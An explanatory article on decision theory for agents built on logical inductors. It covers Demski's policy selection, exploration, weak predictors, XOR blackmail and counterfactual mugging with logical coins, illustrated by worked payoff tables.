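A wealthy trader can push the early estimate for "ten" down to nearly 0, so the agent follows "five". But the agent sometimes explores and draws "ten", which bankrupts the trader just as exploration over actions did. The early estimate for "ten" then rises towards 1, and the agent follows "ten" except when it explores.

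The late market's conditional estimates may be no better than before. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* objects that when exploration depends on an early stage of the inductor, the later stages can determine when exploration won't happen, so the original problem returns. This is a serious objection to "compare". By step n, the market's prices reflect which policy the agent is following. If "compare" always leads to the $5, a wealthy trader can again keep the late conditional estimate of the $10 arbitrarily low.

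In this example, the agent escapes because it ranks policies by their results. When exploration selects "compare", the agent gets only $5, so the early market comes to value "compare" at 0.5. It also comes to value "ten" at 1, so the agent has no reason to consult the faulty late prices again. In a harder problem, the list might contain no simple policy that does well, and the agent might have to compare actions using late prices. The policy would then need its own exploration, based on prices at step n.

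### Choosing a policy or writing a successor

A common way to avoid the problems of a decision theory X is to recommend "son-of-X", the agent that a follower of X would build to replace itself. This recommendation is nearly uninformative, because it doesn't specify how the replacement would reason. The same objection applies to policy selection. If the early market can choose any program, it can choose one that ignores the late prices, runs its own inductor or reasons in some entirely different way.

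Demski conceded the point about arbitrary programs but thought policy selection was somewhat different. In the problems he and his colleagues had studied, the useful policies were short programs that left most of the reasoning to the late market. A policy that acts as the one-stage agent does only has to compare the expected utilities of the actions. A policy that cooperates with another player who will probably cooperate only has to look up the price of the other player's cooperation and the price of a self-referential statement that supplies randomness. In these cases, the early market chooses how to use the later beliefs and does not have to design a reasoner.

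Nothing in the algorithm limits what a policy can compute, so this defence depends on the examples. Demski thought a limit on running time would make sense, but left it out because it would not help him show anything interesting. He would also have preferred policies with an understandable structure over "just blindly choosing programs".

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in a comment whether the proposal differed from UDT2, an earlier variant of updateless decision theory. Demski answered that policy selection, unlike UDT2, has a precise definition. He added that UDT2 is totally updateless, while policy selection is mostly updateless, to a degree that depends on f. He did not expect policy selection to succeed on any problem that UDT2 would get wrong.

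### Early ignorance as a source of counterfactuals

To choose between policies, an agent needs to know what would happen if it followed each one, including those it won't follow. Demski linked the condition "policy(x) = p" to the happy dance problem, which shows that the choice of condition matters. In that problem, an agent has an even chance of receiving $1,000. If it receives the money, it can do an embarrassing dance, which costs it the equivalent of $100. Before it knows whether the money will come, it gives 50% to no money, 40% to money and a dance, and 10% to money without a dance.

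The agent should plan not to dance, since dancing gains it nothing. But suppose it represents the plan to dance as the statement "either there is no money or I dance". Conditioning on this rules out the 10% case, where there is money and the agent doesn't dance. The chance of money becomes 0.4/0.9, or 44%, and the expected value is $400. Conditioning on "either there is no money or I don't dance" rules out the 40% case, where there is money and the agent dances. The chance of money becomes 0.1/0.6, or 17%, and the expected value is $167. Since $400 is more than $167, the agent concludes that it should dance.

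The error disappears if the plan is a fact about the agent's program, namely what it would output on seeing the money, whether or not the money comes. If the program's output has no connection with the money, conditioning on either plan leaves the chance of money at 50%, so planning to dance is worth $450 and planning not to is worth $500. If a predictor examines the program before deciding whether to pay, conditioning on the plan changes the chance of money, as it should. In policy selection, the late market state serves as the observation, and "policy(x) = p" is a statement about the agent's program.

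The agent must also evaluate this condition before it knows too much about itself. In *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT*, Demski argued that self-knowledge removes the difference between judging actions by the evidence they provide and judging them by their causal effects. He assumed that an agent first chooses a probability for each action, called a mixed strategy, and that nothing else influences which action it takes. Anything correlated with the action but not caused by it, such as an earlier forecast, is then correlated only through the mixed strategy. An agent that already knows its mixed strategy learns nothing more about the forecast from its action, so the two ways of judging actions agree. Under both, the agent should take two boxes in Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor.

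Demski proved this under those assumptions and, more tentatively, concluded that an agent that knows itself well has essentially one notion of what would happen if it acted otherwise, and that this notion gives the wrong answer in problems like Newcomb's. He thought such problems called for updateless reasoning or predictable exploration rather than a better theory of counterfactuals. He later became less optimistic about the argument because it leaves out a blackmail problem in which an action's causal effects seem to differ from anything the agent could learn by experiment.

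An agent at step m still lacks some of the knowledge that causes this trouble. The early market can't predict whether the agent will explore, so several policies remain possible. It can also have learned that a predictor running for longer than m steps will be able to compute which policy the agent follows. Conditioning on a policy therefore changes the expected forecast, and the agent needs no separate theory of counterfactuals. Earlier designs got a similar effect by averaging over a sequence of decision problems, but this one doesn't depend on a problem's position in a sequence.

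In a passage he later added to *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski wrote that someone analysing a decision problem from outside can treat it as a function, put in different agents and compare the payoffs. The agent inside the problem has no such function, because its own program is one of the facts about its world. He thought that theories which supply the missing function by redefining "what would happen if" have so much freedom that they can justify almost any answer. If the agent goes back to an early market state, ordinary conditional probabilities give it most of the outside observer's function.

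This replaces one postulate with another, since the agent now needs a step at which to stop. Demski recognised that each step gives a different function, depending on how much the market has computed, and that none stands out as the correct one. He thought only that some steps have most of the properties people want from counterfactuals.

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* tried to define counterfactuals for logical inductors explicitly, using predictable exploration, in order to build agents that do well against predictors that simulate them. Its author later added a note that the article has major flaws. Demski wrote in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he had regarded the problem as "mostly settled" for about a year, provided some of the math worked out, though he had not yet developed the detailed theory.

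## Predictors that read the agent's policy

In the choice between $5 and $10, the payoff depends only on what the agent takes. Problems are harder for policy selection when someone forecasts the agent's behaviour and acts on the forecast before the agent acts. Demski considered three such problems: Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor, an agent whose creator runs it only if it will plant flowers, and a blackmail letter from someone who knows how the agent will respond. He sketched arguments, again about behaviour in the limit, that the agent can do well in each if it commits early enough.

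### A predictor weaker than the agent

Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. The forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* takes the puzzle from Gary Drescher and credits Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model of it. The predictor knows in general terms how the agent decides, and the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. This extra power costs the agent the million.

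With logical inductors, the agent runs the inductor to step n, and the predictor runs the same inductor only to a smaller step, g(n). For example, if g(n) is the square root of n and the agent runs to step 1,000,000, the predictor runs to step 1,000. Let p be the price at step g(n) of "the agent takes only the opaque box". The transparent box always holds $1,000, and Demski considered two ways of filling the opaque box. Under a proportional rule, the predictor puts in p × $1,000,000. Under a threshold rule, it puts in the whole $1,000,000 if p is at least 95%, and nothing otherwise.

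The one-stage agent passes step 1,000 on its way to step 1,000,000, so it can look up p and work out what the opaque box contains. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the box contains, so the agent takes both. The predictor's market prices reflect the agent's behavior in earlier problems, so p falls towards 0 and the box is soon empty. The agent then gets only $1,000, even though it simulates the predictor accurately.

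Exploration only reinforces this, for the reason that Garrabrant gave when the agent's own market was the predictor. At step g(n), the predictor can't foresee when the agent will explore, so the agent's experience always shows taking both boxes to be worth $1,000 more. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives the same account of the standard agent and the same final income of $1,000 a round. (Under the proportional rule, exploring 1% of the time forever would keep p at about 1% and leave about $10,000 in the box. That money disappears as the exploration rate shrinks.)

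An exploring agent can take both boxes even when the predictor is only slightly weaker than the agent. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* examines such a case, in which the predictor runs to step n − 1.

### Committing before the predictor looks

Now suppose the agent uses policy selection with f(n) = ⌊log2 n⌋, which is 19 here. Events happen in this order.

1. At step 19, the agent ranks its policies with the early prices and picks one, or explores and draws one at random.
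2. By step 1,000, the predictor has worked out the early prices, the ranking and whether the agent explored. It therefore knows which policy the agent will follow, and sets p accordingly.
3. At step 1,000,000, the policy reads the late market state and returns an action.

If the agent draws the policy "take both", the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If it draws "take only the opaque box", the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. The early market learns both values from exploration, and the agent settles on the second policy. At step 1,000,000, the late market's prices still imply that taking both boxes would bring an extra $1,000, but the policy doesn't depend on those prices, so the agent still takes only the opaque box. If the policy did depend on them, as "act as the one-stage agent would" does, the predictor would expect two-boxing and the agent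 would get $1,000.

A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* described this in terms of logical time, the order in which computations can take account of one another. If an agent thinks less before deciding, more computations can take account of its decision, including other people's forecasts. In this problem, the agent that commits also collects the million, which is not true of every problem that seems to call for updateless choice.

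Exploration now costs more because the predictor responds to it. If the agent explores 1% of the time and half of those draws are "take both", it loses $999,000 in one of every 200 problems on average, or about $5,000 per problem. The one-stage agent avoided this loss, but it never learned that it could do better.

### What the best policy is under each rule

The best policy depends on how the predictor pays. Let q be the probability with which a policy takes only the opaque box, and suppose the predictor's price p equals q. Under the proportional rule, the policy earns q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 on average, or $1,000 + q × $999,000. This is highest when q is 100%, and each percentage point below that costs $9,990. Under the threshold rule, the predictor fills the box whenever q is at least 95%, and the policy then earns $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 on average.

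| Chance of taking only the opaque box | Proportional rule | 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 95.1% | $951,049 | $1,000,049 |
| 90% | $900,100 | $100 |
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under the threshold rule, the agent does best by taking only the opaque box slightly more than 95% of the time, which earns almost $1,000,050 on average. The extra $50 comes from also taking the $1,000 in the transparent box one time in twenty. The policy needs a small margin above 95% because the predictor's price only approaches the true probability in the limit, and the agent would lose the whole million if the price were just below the threshold.

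This policy also needs randomness that the predictor can't predict. It can use a statement about the predictor's own market state, such as "the price of this statement at step g(n) is below 4.9%". The predictor's price for that statement tends to 4.9%, and the agent, which runs for longer, can look up whether the statement is true. If the policy takes both boxes only when it is true, the predictor's price for one-boxing tends to 95.1%. The statements that decide exploration wouldn't work here, because they are random only relative to step f(n), and the predictor has worked them out by step g(n).

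A policy can also use later knowledge. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* shows the benefit with an example built for a different kind of agent. The predictor runs to step n − 1 and uses the proportional rule. The agent also gets a $1,000,000 bonus for taking both boxes when a statement X is true. X is self-referential, so the predictor assigns it a probability of 50%, but the agent can check it at step n. Always taking only the opaque box earns $1,000,000. Always taking both earns $1,000 plus half of the bonus on average, or $501,000. If the agent takes both only when X is true, the predictor always puts in $500,000, and the agent gets another $1,001,000 half of the time, for an average of $1,000,500.

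The post first considers an agent that chooses between actions at step n and uses early beliefs to judge any action it is nearly sure it won't take. When X is false, this agent correctly values the opaque box at $500,000. But its early beliefs don't include whether X is true, so it values taking both at $501,000 and wrongly takes both. Policy selection avoids this mistake because the early market only has to value the rule "take both if X is true", and the late market supplies the truth about X. The example doesn't use the later part of the post, which its author withdrew.

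### When the commitment comes after the forecast

All of this requires f(n) to be well below g(n). Suppose instead that f(n) is n/2, or 500,000, while the predictor still stops at step 1,000. The predictor can no longer compute which policy the agent has picked. The early market has already computed p, so it treats the content of the opaque box as fixed and values "take both" at $1,000 more than "take only the opaque box". Exploration confirms this, because the predictor has no access to a draw that the agent makes at step 500,000. The agent has the same problem as the one-stage agent, except that it chooses a bad policy instead of a bad action, and it ends up with $1,000.

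f(n) must be more than one step below g(n), because the predictor needs some steps to reconstruct the early prices, rank the policies as the agent did, and work out what the winning policy will do. Demski required f(n) to be "sufficiently small compared to g(n)" but did not calculate the margin.

No single choice of f is early enough for every predictor. If the predictor ran only log2(log2 n) steps, it would stop at step 4 when n is 1,000,000, and an agent that committed at step 19 would be too late. A more slowly growing f would handle this predictor as well, but the agent would commit with worse beliefs. Other problems also constrain f.

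These step counts refer to a single inductor that the agent and the predictor share. The predictor might instead be an ordinary program whose running time is polynomial in n. If, as Demski assumes, the inductor withstands exponential-time traders, an early market with f(n) = log2 n eventually prices everything such a program can compute, including the program's own forecast. The forecast would then look fixed to the early market, and the agent would take both boxes. Against this kind of predictor, f has to grow more slowly than log2 n.

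### Why proof search seems to rule out the same move

Agents that reason by searching for proofs have the same trouble with weaker predictors, and they do not seem able to commit early. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box if it proves that the agent will take only that box.

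The outcome depends on whose axioms are stronger. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements. If the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, the agent can prove that the opaque box is full exactly when the agent takes only that box. It finds no proof that any action yields $1,001,000, but it finds a proof that taking the opaque box alone yields $1,000,000, so it takes only that box and gets the money.

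If the agent and predictor swap axioms, the agent uses Peano arithmetic and has time to simulate the predictor, which searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. If the box is full, the agent can verify this and prove that taking both yields $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. The predictor can prove in ZFC that the agent will take both, so it leaves the box empty. The post proves both results, given a large enough limit on proof length, though a commenter thought some of the proofs would be longer than the post states.

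Another comment pointed out that the agent's axioms in the losing case don't establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One could therefore argue that taking both boxes is right, since the predictor might fill the box by mistake. The commenter still worried that the agent proves that taking one box yields $0 but can't prove that it yields $1,000,000. An unbiased agent would prove either both claims or neither. It could prove both because each is trivially true of an action it doesn't take.

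The comments on *Predictable Exploration* discuss whether such an agent could win by stopping early. Suppose the predictor uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and searches for time T1. The agent uses plain Peano arithmetic and could search for a much longer time T2. If the agent stopped at a time T0 far below T1, it could reason that if it takes only the opaque box, there is a short proof of this, so the predictor will find the proof and the box will be full. The agent would only need to know that the proof exists, not trust the predictor's axioms.

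But an agent that always stopped at T0 would waste most of its computing power in problems where thinking longer helps. It should stop early in this problem and keep thinking in others. To justify that choice, it must prove at the same moment that it is still early enough for the predictor to foresee its action and that the predictor won't reach a false conclusion. Without the second proof, it might do better to wait, take both boxes and hope for $1,001,000.

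Löb's theorem makes the second proof difficult, because a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. A system therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, let alone that whatever a stronger system proves is true. A bounded version of the theorem applies to proofs of limited length. The agent could check the predictor's whole search directly, but this would take about as long as the search itself, and by then the agent would no longer be early. The commenter thought it "very unlikely" that any proof length would meet both requirements, an informal judgement that nobody in the discussion proved.

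A logical inductor can learn to rely on a predictor without proving that it is sound. If the predictor's forecasts keep matching what the agent does, traders who bet on them make money, and the market comes to trust the forecasts even when they rest on stronger axioms than its own. Stronger axioms and more computing power are separate advantages for agents that search for proofs, but for logical inductors both thus reduce to the number of steps. The same commenter expected that logical inductors would quite likely have a window in which the market already trusts the predictor and the predictor can still predict the agent's choice.

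Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that the same theorem has long obstructed work on agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong gave no positive results, but their paper sketches some for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

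### Other ways to defer to a simpler self

Asymptotic decision theory, the subject of the 2018 post mentioned above, is another design built on logical inductors that gets the million from a weak predictor. The agent has a finite list of models called embedders, each of which takes in a strategy and returns a payoff. It discards any embedder that doesn't return the agent's actual payoffs when given the agent itself as the strategy. From the rest, it picks the embedder with the highest possible payoff and follows the strategy that gets that payoff. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the accurate embedder uses the strategy it is given for both the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice, so it returns $1,000,000 for "always take only the opaque box". The agent doesn't need to explore to find this out.

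The optimism in this design works only if the list of embedders is finite. Suppose that for every number k, the list had an embedder in which pressing a button gives the agent k electric shocks and then pays out forever. However many shocks the agent had received, the next press would pay under some remaining embedder, so the agent would keep pressing. The design also handles only single choices, and the post leaves open whether it does as well as it should on the remaining embedders. Demski thought that policy selection fulfills the hopes behind the theory by using the early market, which doesn't yet reflect the forecast, as the embedder.

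The weak predictor can also be another, smaller agent. *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* describes a powerful agent that wants to cooperate with a much weaker one. The weaker agent will cooperate only if it can see that the powerful agent will decide by quick, simple reasoning. If the powerful agent uses its full ability to simulate the weaker one, it sees that the weaker one will defect, so it defects too. Both would have done better if the powerful agent had deferred to its early beliefs.

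Those early beliefs then have to cover problems that come up only much later. Demski's algorithm handles this by pricing an unknown problem x. The post on implicit beliefs instead proposes an early inductor that answers questions, taking extra time only in proportion to a question's length. A question about problem number one quadrillion would get barely more time than one about problem number one trillion, because the number is only three digits longer. A weak predictor that can read the question could plausibly follow the answer.

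An ordinary logical inductor can't work this way, because each statement's price can depend on the prices of all the others, and the algorithm must find them together. The post's solution orders statements by length. A trader betting on a statement may look only at the prices of statements of the same length or shorter, and it carries its money from shorter statements to longer ones. Each price then takes only finitely many calculations, and no trader can overspend. The author ran into many other technical obstacles and did not get the full decision theory to behave sensibly on top of this inductor.

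### The agent that must plant flowers

In Demski's second problem, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it a more or less arbitrary utility function. The creator examines the code carefully and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting is costly to the agent, but never existing would be worse. Suppose existing is worth 0.5 to it, planting costs 0.1, and never existing is worth 0.

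An agent that takes its own existence for granted compares 0.4 for planting with 0.5 for not planting, so it does not plant. The creator foresees this and never runs it, so it gets 0. An agent that predictably plants gets 0.4. The problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where seeing the million corresponds to existing here.

Policy selection works if the agent's existence is still uncertain at step f(n). This is possible when U(n) covers the whole situation, including worlds where the creator doesn't run the agent, and assigns those worlds a utility of 0. The creator then acts like the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor. If the creator studies the agent with g(n) steps of the inductor and f(n) is well below g(n), the early market does not yet predict the creator's decision, but it can learn that the decision depends on the policy. It values "plant"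 at 0.4 and "don't plant" at 0. The agent therefore picks "plant", and the policy still plants after the late market assigns certainty to the agent's existence.

But designers might well put information about the agent into the deductive process from the start, such as axioms describing the agent or readings from its sensors. If the agent's existence follows from these and the early market has noticed, the price of "the agent exists" is already near 1 at step f(n). Conditional on "don't plant", the early market no longer expects the creator to have left the agent switched off. It expects the creator to have made a mistake, and values the policy at 0.5. The agent therefore picks "don't plant", and a competent creator never runs it. (If the creator never makes mistakes, "the agent exists and doesn't plant" has a price near 0, and the conditional estimate is a ratio of two tiny prices, which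 can take almost any value.)

A more slowly growing f helps only if, at some step, the early market can compare policies sensibly but has not yet inferred that the agent exists. If the axioms state that the agent exists, there may be no such step. So whether policy selection solves the problem depends on where the designers put this information, even though the payoffs are the same in both versions.

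### Blackmail that works only on those who pay

In the first two problems, the agent's policy affects how much it can get. The third problem tests for the opposite mistake of crediting a policy with an effect it doesn't have. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Soares and Fallenstein (2015), contains an early version in which an artificial agent trades on the stock market. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher with access to its source code exploits this belief. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) replaces the scandal with termites and calls the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical operation meaning "exactly one of the two".

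In this version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all of this. Suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the forecast is always right.

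| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

An evidential agent that has received the letter pays, because given the letter, the probability of termites is 0 if it pays and 1 if it refuses, so it expects to lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. But the agent's policy affects only whether it gets a letter, not whether it has termites. Among 10,000 homeowners who would pay, 100 have termites and the other 9,900 get a letter, so together they lose $100 million to termites and $9.9 million to the predictor. Among 10,000 who would refuse, 100 have termites and get a letter, and together they lose $100 million.

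Paying is therefore a bad policy whatever the predictor's accuracy. A payer loses $1,000 each time a letter arrives, a refuser never does, and both have termites equally often. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, the evidential agent pays even if it is already nearly certain that it will pay.

### Sending a letter to a logical inductor

An agent built on a logical inductor learns about the blackmail letter only if its deductive process releases the letter's text to its market. But the predictor must know how the agent would respond before it decides whether to send the letter. In Demski's solution, the predictor runs a copy of the agent whose deductive process contains the letter, whether or not a real letter will go out, and observes whether the copy pays. It then checks for the disaster and sends the real letter if the copy pays or the disaster has occurred, but not both.

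The copy and the real agent use the same early market to choose their policy. If they follow "refuse", the predictor sends the letter only when there is a disaster. If they follow "pay", it sends the letter only when there is none. The early market's price for a disaster is 1% given either policy, so the expected loss is $10,000 for refusing and $10,990 for paying, and the agent refuses. Demski claimed that policy selection converges to this result.

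The one-stage agent decides after the letter has arrived, so its response depends on whether the predictor can foresee its exploration. The simulated copy explores exactly when the real agent does, so the agent observes that after a letter, paying goes with a sound house and refusing goes with termites, and it learns to pay. A weaker predictor that could not foresee exploration would send letters to a habitual payer only when there were no termites. When the agent occasionally refused, it would save $1,000 and still have no termites, so it would learn to refuse. Unpredictable exploration makes the forecast independent of whether the agent explores, which costs the agent a million dollars in Newcomb's problem but protects it here.

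An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses to pay the blackmailer, because paying can't change whether there are termites. But it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because its choice can't change what is in them. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes only the opaque box, but it pays the blackmailer. *Functional Decision Theory* proposes that the agent consider what would follow if its decision procedure had a different output, which leads it to refuse the blackmailer and take only the opaque box. The agent needs a map of which facts depend on that output, and the paper assumes that it already has one. The paper describes working out such maps from observation and experiment as "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of the theory.

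In policy selection, the early market has to learn these dependencies from exploration. By trying both policies, it can learn that the box is full for one-boxers and empty for two-boxers, and that termites are equally common among payers and refusers. The second fact takes much longer to learn from payoffs alone. With a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, the loss has a standard deviation of about $99,500 per problem, while the difference between the policies is $990. It would take about 20,000 trials of each policy before the random error in the comparison shrank to the size of that difference. Once the agent has settled on refusing, it tries paying only when it explores.

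The letter must also arrive after the agent has committed. If the deductive process had already released it by step f(n), the early market would evaluate both policies on the assumption that there was a letter. The expected loss would be $1,000 given "pay" and $1,000,000 given "refuse", so the agent would commit to paying.

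## Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that commits early and keeps to its policy collects a million dollars. Counterfactual mugging is a harder test, because an agent that has to pay to keep its commitment gets nothing in return. A reliable predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid $100 on tails. If it lands tails, Omega explains the arrangement and asks for the $100.

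Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega computes the digit and asks for $100 if it is even. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even.

| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | gains $10,000 | loses $100 |
| Agent would refuse | $0 | $0 |

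The digit is 8, so Omega asks. An agent that pays is $100 poorer, and no coin could have landed differently.

When the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Nesov's example uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and an agent that computes the digit and pays only if it is odd. If Omega ran this agent unchanged, it would see the agent pay. Nesov's Omega instead edits the agent's program so that the test for oddness returns "false". The edited program refuses to pay, so the agent gets nothing.

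A commenter objected that there is no objective fact about what a program would do if a digit of pi were different, so the result depends on how Omega makes the edit. The objection doesn't apply if Omega only tells the agent that the digit is even and watches its response, because that is the same as running the program on a particular input. In policy selection, the input is the late market state, so Omega can run the policy on a market state that gives "the digit is even" a price near 1.

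### Why an agent that knows the digit refuses

By step n, the one-stage agent's market has priced the digit correctly. If Omega asks for money, the digit is even, so the agent expects to lose $100 by paying and nothing by refusing. Exploration confirms this, because paying after a request never brings a reward. The agent refuses, and Omega foresees the refusal, so the agent gets nothing when the digit is odd.

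Better reasoning about untaken actions would not change the result. Demski's *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) describes an agent that can always work out correctly what would happen if it acted differently. This agent takes the $10 in the 5-and-10 problem, but it still refuses to pay Omega, because the digit is even and paying would not make it odd.

The argument for paying starts from what the agent would have wanted before it knew the digit. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi and must write a successor that can, which will then face this problem. The AI's only relevant choice is whether the successor pays, which is the same as accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on digits of pi at all would accept. If it would refuse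 to pay in its successor's place, it is not reflectively consistent.

Someone who has already computed the digit can object that the bet is already lost and that nobody ever agreed to it. Nesov thought that an AI acting on human preferences should pay, but he was less sure that a person should. He suspected that learning the digit might change what a person wants, and he had changed his mind about the conclusion more than once.

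Another commenter's argument applies even after the agent has computed the digit. If the digit is odd, Omega runs an edited copy of the agent in which the computation returns "even". An agent that computes "even" therefore can't tell whether it is the real agent or the copy. If it gives each possibility 50%, paying costs the real agent $100 in one case and earns it $10,000 in the other, for an average gain of $4,950. The argument doesn't apply if Omega makes its forecast without running a copy, because the agent then can't be one.

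### What the early market expects

Policy selection needs a digit that is too hard for the early market to predict but not for the late one. Let the coin for problem n be the parity of the 2^n-th digit of pi. Known methods take roughly 2^n operations or more to compute this digit. Demski assumes an inductor that exponential-time traders cannot exploit, so traders at step n have enough time to compute the digit and the late market prices it correctly. The early step is f(n) = log2 n, when traders have far fewer than 2^n operations. If no efficient rule predicts these digits, the theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues on pseudorandom sequences implies that the early price of "the digit is even" tends to 50%.

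The early market then compares two policies. Refusing is worth $0, and paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

For this comparison, the market must also have learned that Omega rewards agents whose policy is to pay. It can learn this from exploration, because Omega runs for long enough to work out which policy the agent has drawn. The market needs only a few trials. The payoff from the paying policy is always $5,050 above or below its average, so after ten trials the random error in the estimate is about $1,600, a third of the difference between the policies. In the blackmail problem, the same comparison took about 20,000 trials.

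Once the agent has chosen to pay, it pays whenever Omega asks, even though the late market gives "the digit is even" a probability near 1. Demski claimed that policy selection converges to this behaviour as long as the coin is too difficult for the market to compute at step f(n). He argued that paying has the higher expected value before the market's probabilities reflect the digit, but he gave no formal proof. A more slowly growing f extends the result to easier coins, but the agent then chooses with worse beliefs.

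A commenter asked whether the agent could commit to ignoring the coin. Demski agreed that this would work here, but he did not think that information divides neatly into facts an agent should ignore and facts it should use. He preferred to ask how the agent wants its action to depend on each piece of information.

### The break-even price

The early market does not have to be evenly split for paying to look better. Let p be its price for "the digit is odd". The expected value of the paying policy is

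p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100 = p × $10,100 − $100.

Always paying has positive expected value when p is above 100/10,100, or 1/101 (about 0.99%). If a calibrated market assigned that probability to many digits, about one in every 101 would be odd. An agent that always paid would then win $10,000 once and lose $100 a hundred times, so it would break even.

| Early price of "the digit is odd" | Expected value of paying |
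|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 10% | $910 |
| 2% | $102 |
| 1% | $1 |
| 0.5% | −$49.50 |
| 0% | −$100 |

The market must therefore be more than 99% sure that the digit is even before the agent commits to refusing. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the stakes. It would be about 99.99% with a reward of $1,000,000 and 50% with a reward of $100.

For a digit of pi, the price will probably stay near 50% until some trader can compute the digit, then move quickly to 0 or 1. Other logical coins give partial evidence along the way, and the agent's decision can change more than once. Suppose Omega pays the reward if a randomly chosen number near 10^50 is prime, and asks for $100 if it is not. About one in 115 numbers of that size is prime, so a price based only on the number's size is 0.87%. Paying is then worth about −$12, and the agent refuses. If traders take into account that the number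 is odd, the price doubles to 1.7%, paying is worth about $75, and the agent pays. If a trader then finds a factor, the price falls to 0 and the agent refuses again.

If the early market prices already give a probability near 1 that the digit is odd, the expected value of paying is nearly $10,000, so the agent commits to paying. Whether it gets the money depends on how much of the agent Omega edits. If Omega changes only the late market state, the edited agent still follows the commitment and pays when asked, so the real agent gets the money. If Omega also changes the early prices, the edited agent is sure from the start that the digit is even and commits to refusing, so the real agent gets nothing.

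### A bit that the predictor does not know

Garrabrant gave a formal relative of counterfactual mugging in his post on the obstacles to decision theory with logical inductors. The agent again takes $5 or $10. At each step n there is also a random bit b_n, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which no computation can reveal. The agent's deductive process releases b_n by step n. The predictor has its own logical inductor, with prices Q_n. It is much more powerful than the agent and can work out exactly what the agent would do given either value of the bit, but it learns the bit itself only much later. The utility is

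U_n = (A_n + b_n · 100 · Q_n(A_n = 5 given b_n = 0)) / 1000.

The agent always keeps the money it takes. If the bit is 1, it also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. Taking the $5 when the bit is 0 therefore corresponds to paying Omega. The agent has four policies, and the predictor forecasts each one correctly.

| Takes if bit is 0 | Takes if bit is 1 | Payoff if bit is 0 | Payoff if bit is 1 | Average |
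|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| $5 | $10 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |
| $5 | $5 | $5 | $105 | $55.00 |
| $10 | $5 | $10 | $5 | $7.50 |

An agent that learns from exploration ends up with the first policy. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done with a 0, so taking the $10 brings $5 more. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, and taking the $10 again brings $5 more. So the agent almost always takes the $10 and averages $47.50 less than it could have.

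Garrabrant made the predictor strong enough to foresee exploration, so the failure has a different cause from the one in his earlier example, where the agent's own market was the predictor. If the agent did not know the bit, it would get $55 on average when it explored taking the $5 and $10 when it explored taking the $10, so it would learn to take the $5. (Garrabrant says in his post that the agent converges to the $10 in this case, but his reasoning about rewards leads to the $5.) Knowing the bit costs the agent money because it then judges each action only by the result for the bit's actual value.

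Ignoring the bit would earn $55 on average, $2.50 less than the best policy. The agent should take the $10 when the bit is 1, because the predictor rewards only what the agent would do if the bit were 0. This supports Demski's point that an agent needs to choose how to respond to information, not just which information to discard.

Garrabrant thought the problem looked contrived but that people face versions of it all the time. Someone who does not know a secret may still refuse to answer questions about it, despite the social awkwardness, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do know one. He also wrote that poker "is all about this phenomenon". A player who bets heavily only with strong cards reveals their strength to the other players, so the player does better by betting heavily on some weak hands too, even if some of them lose money.

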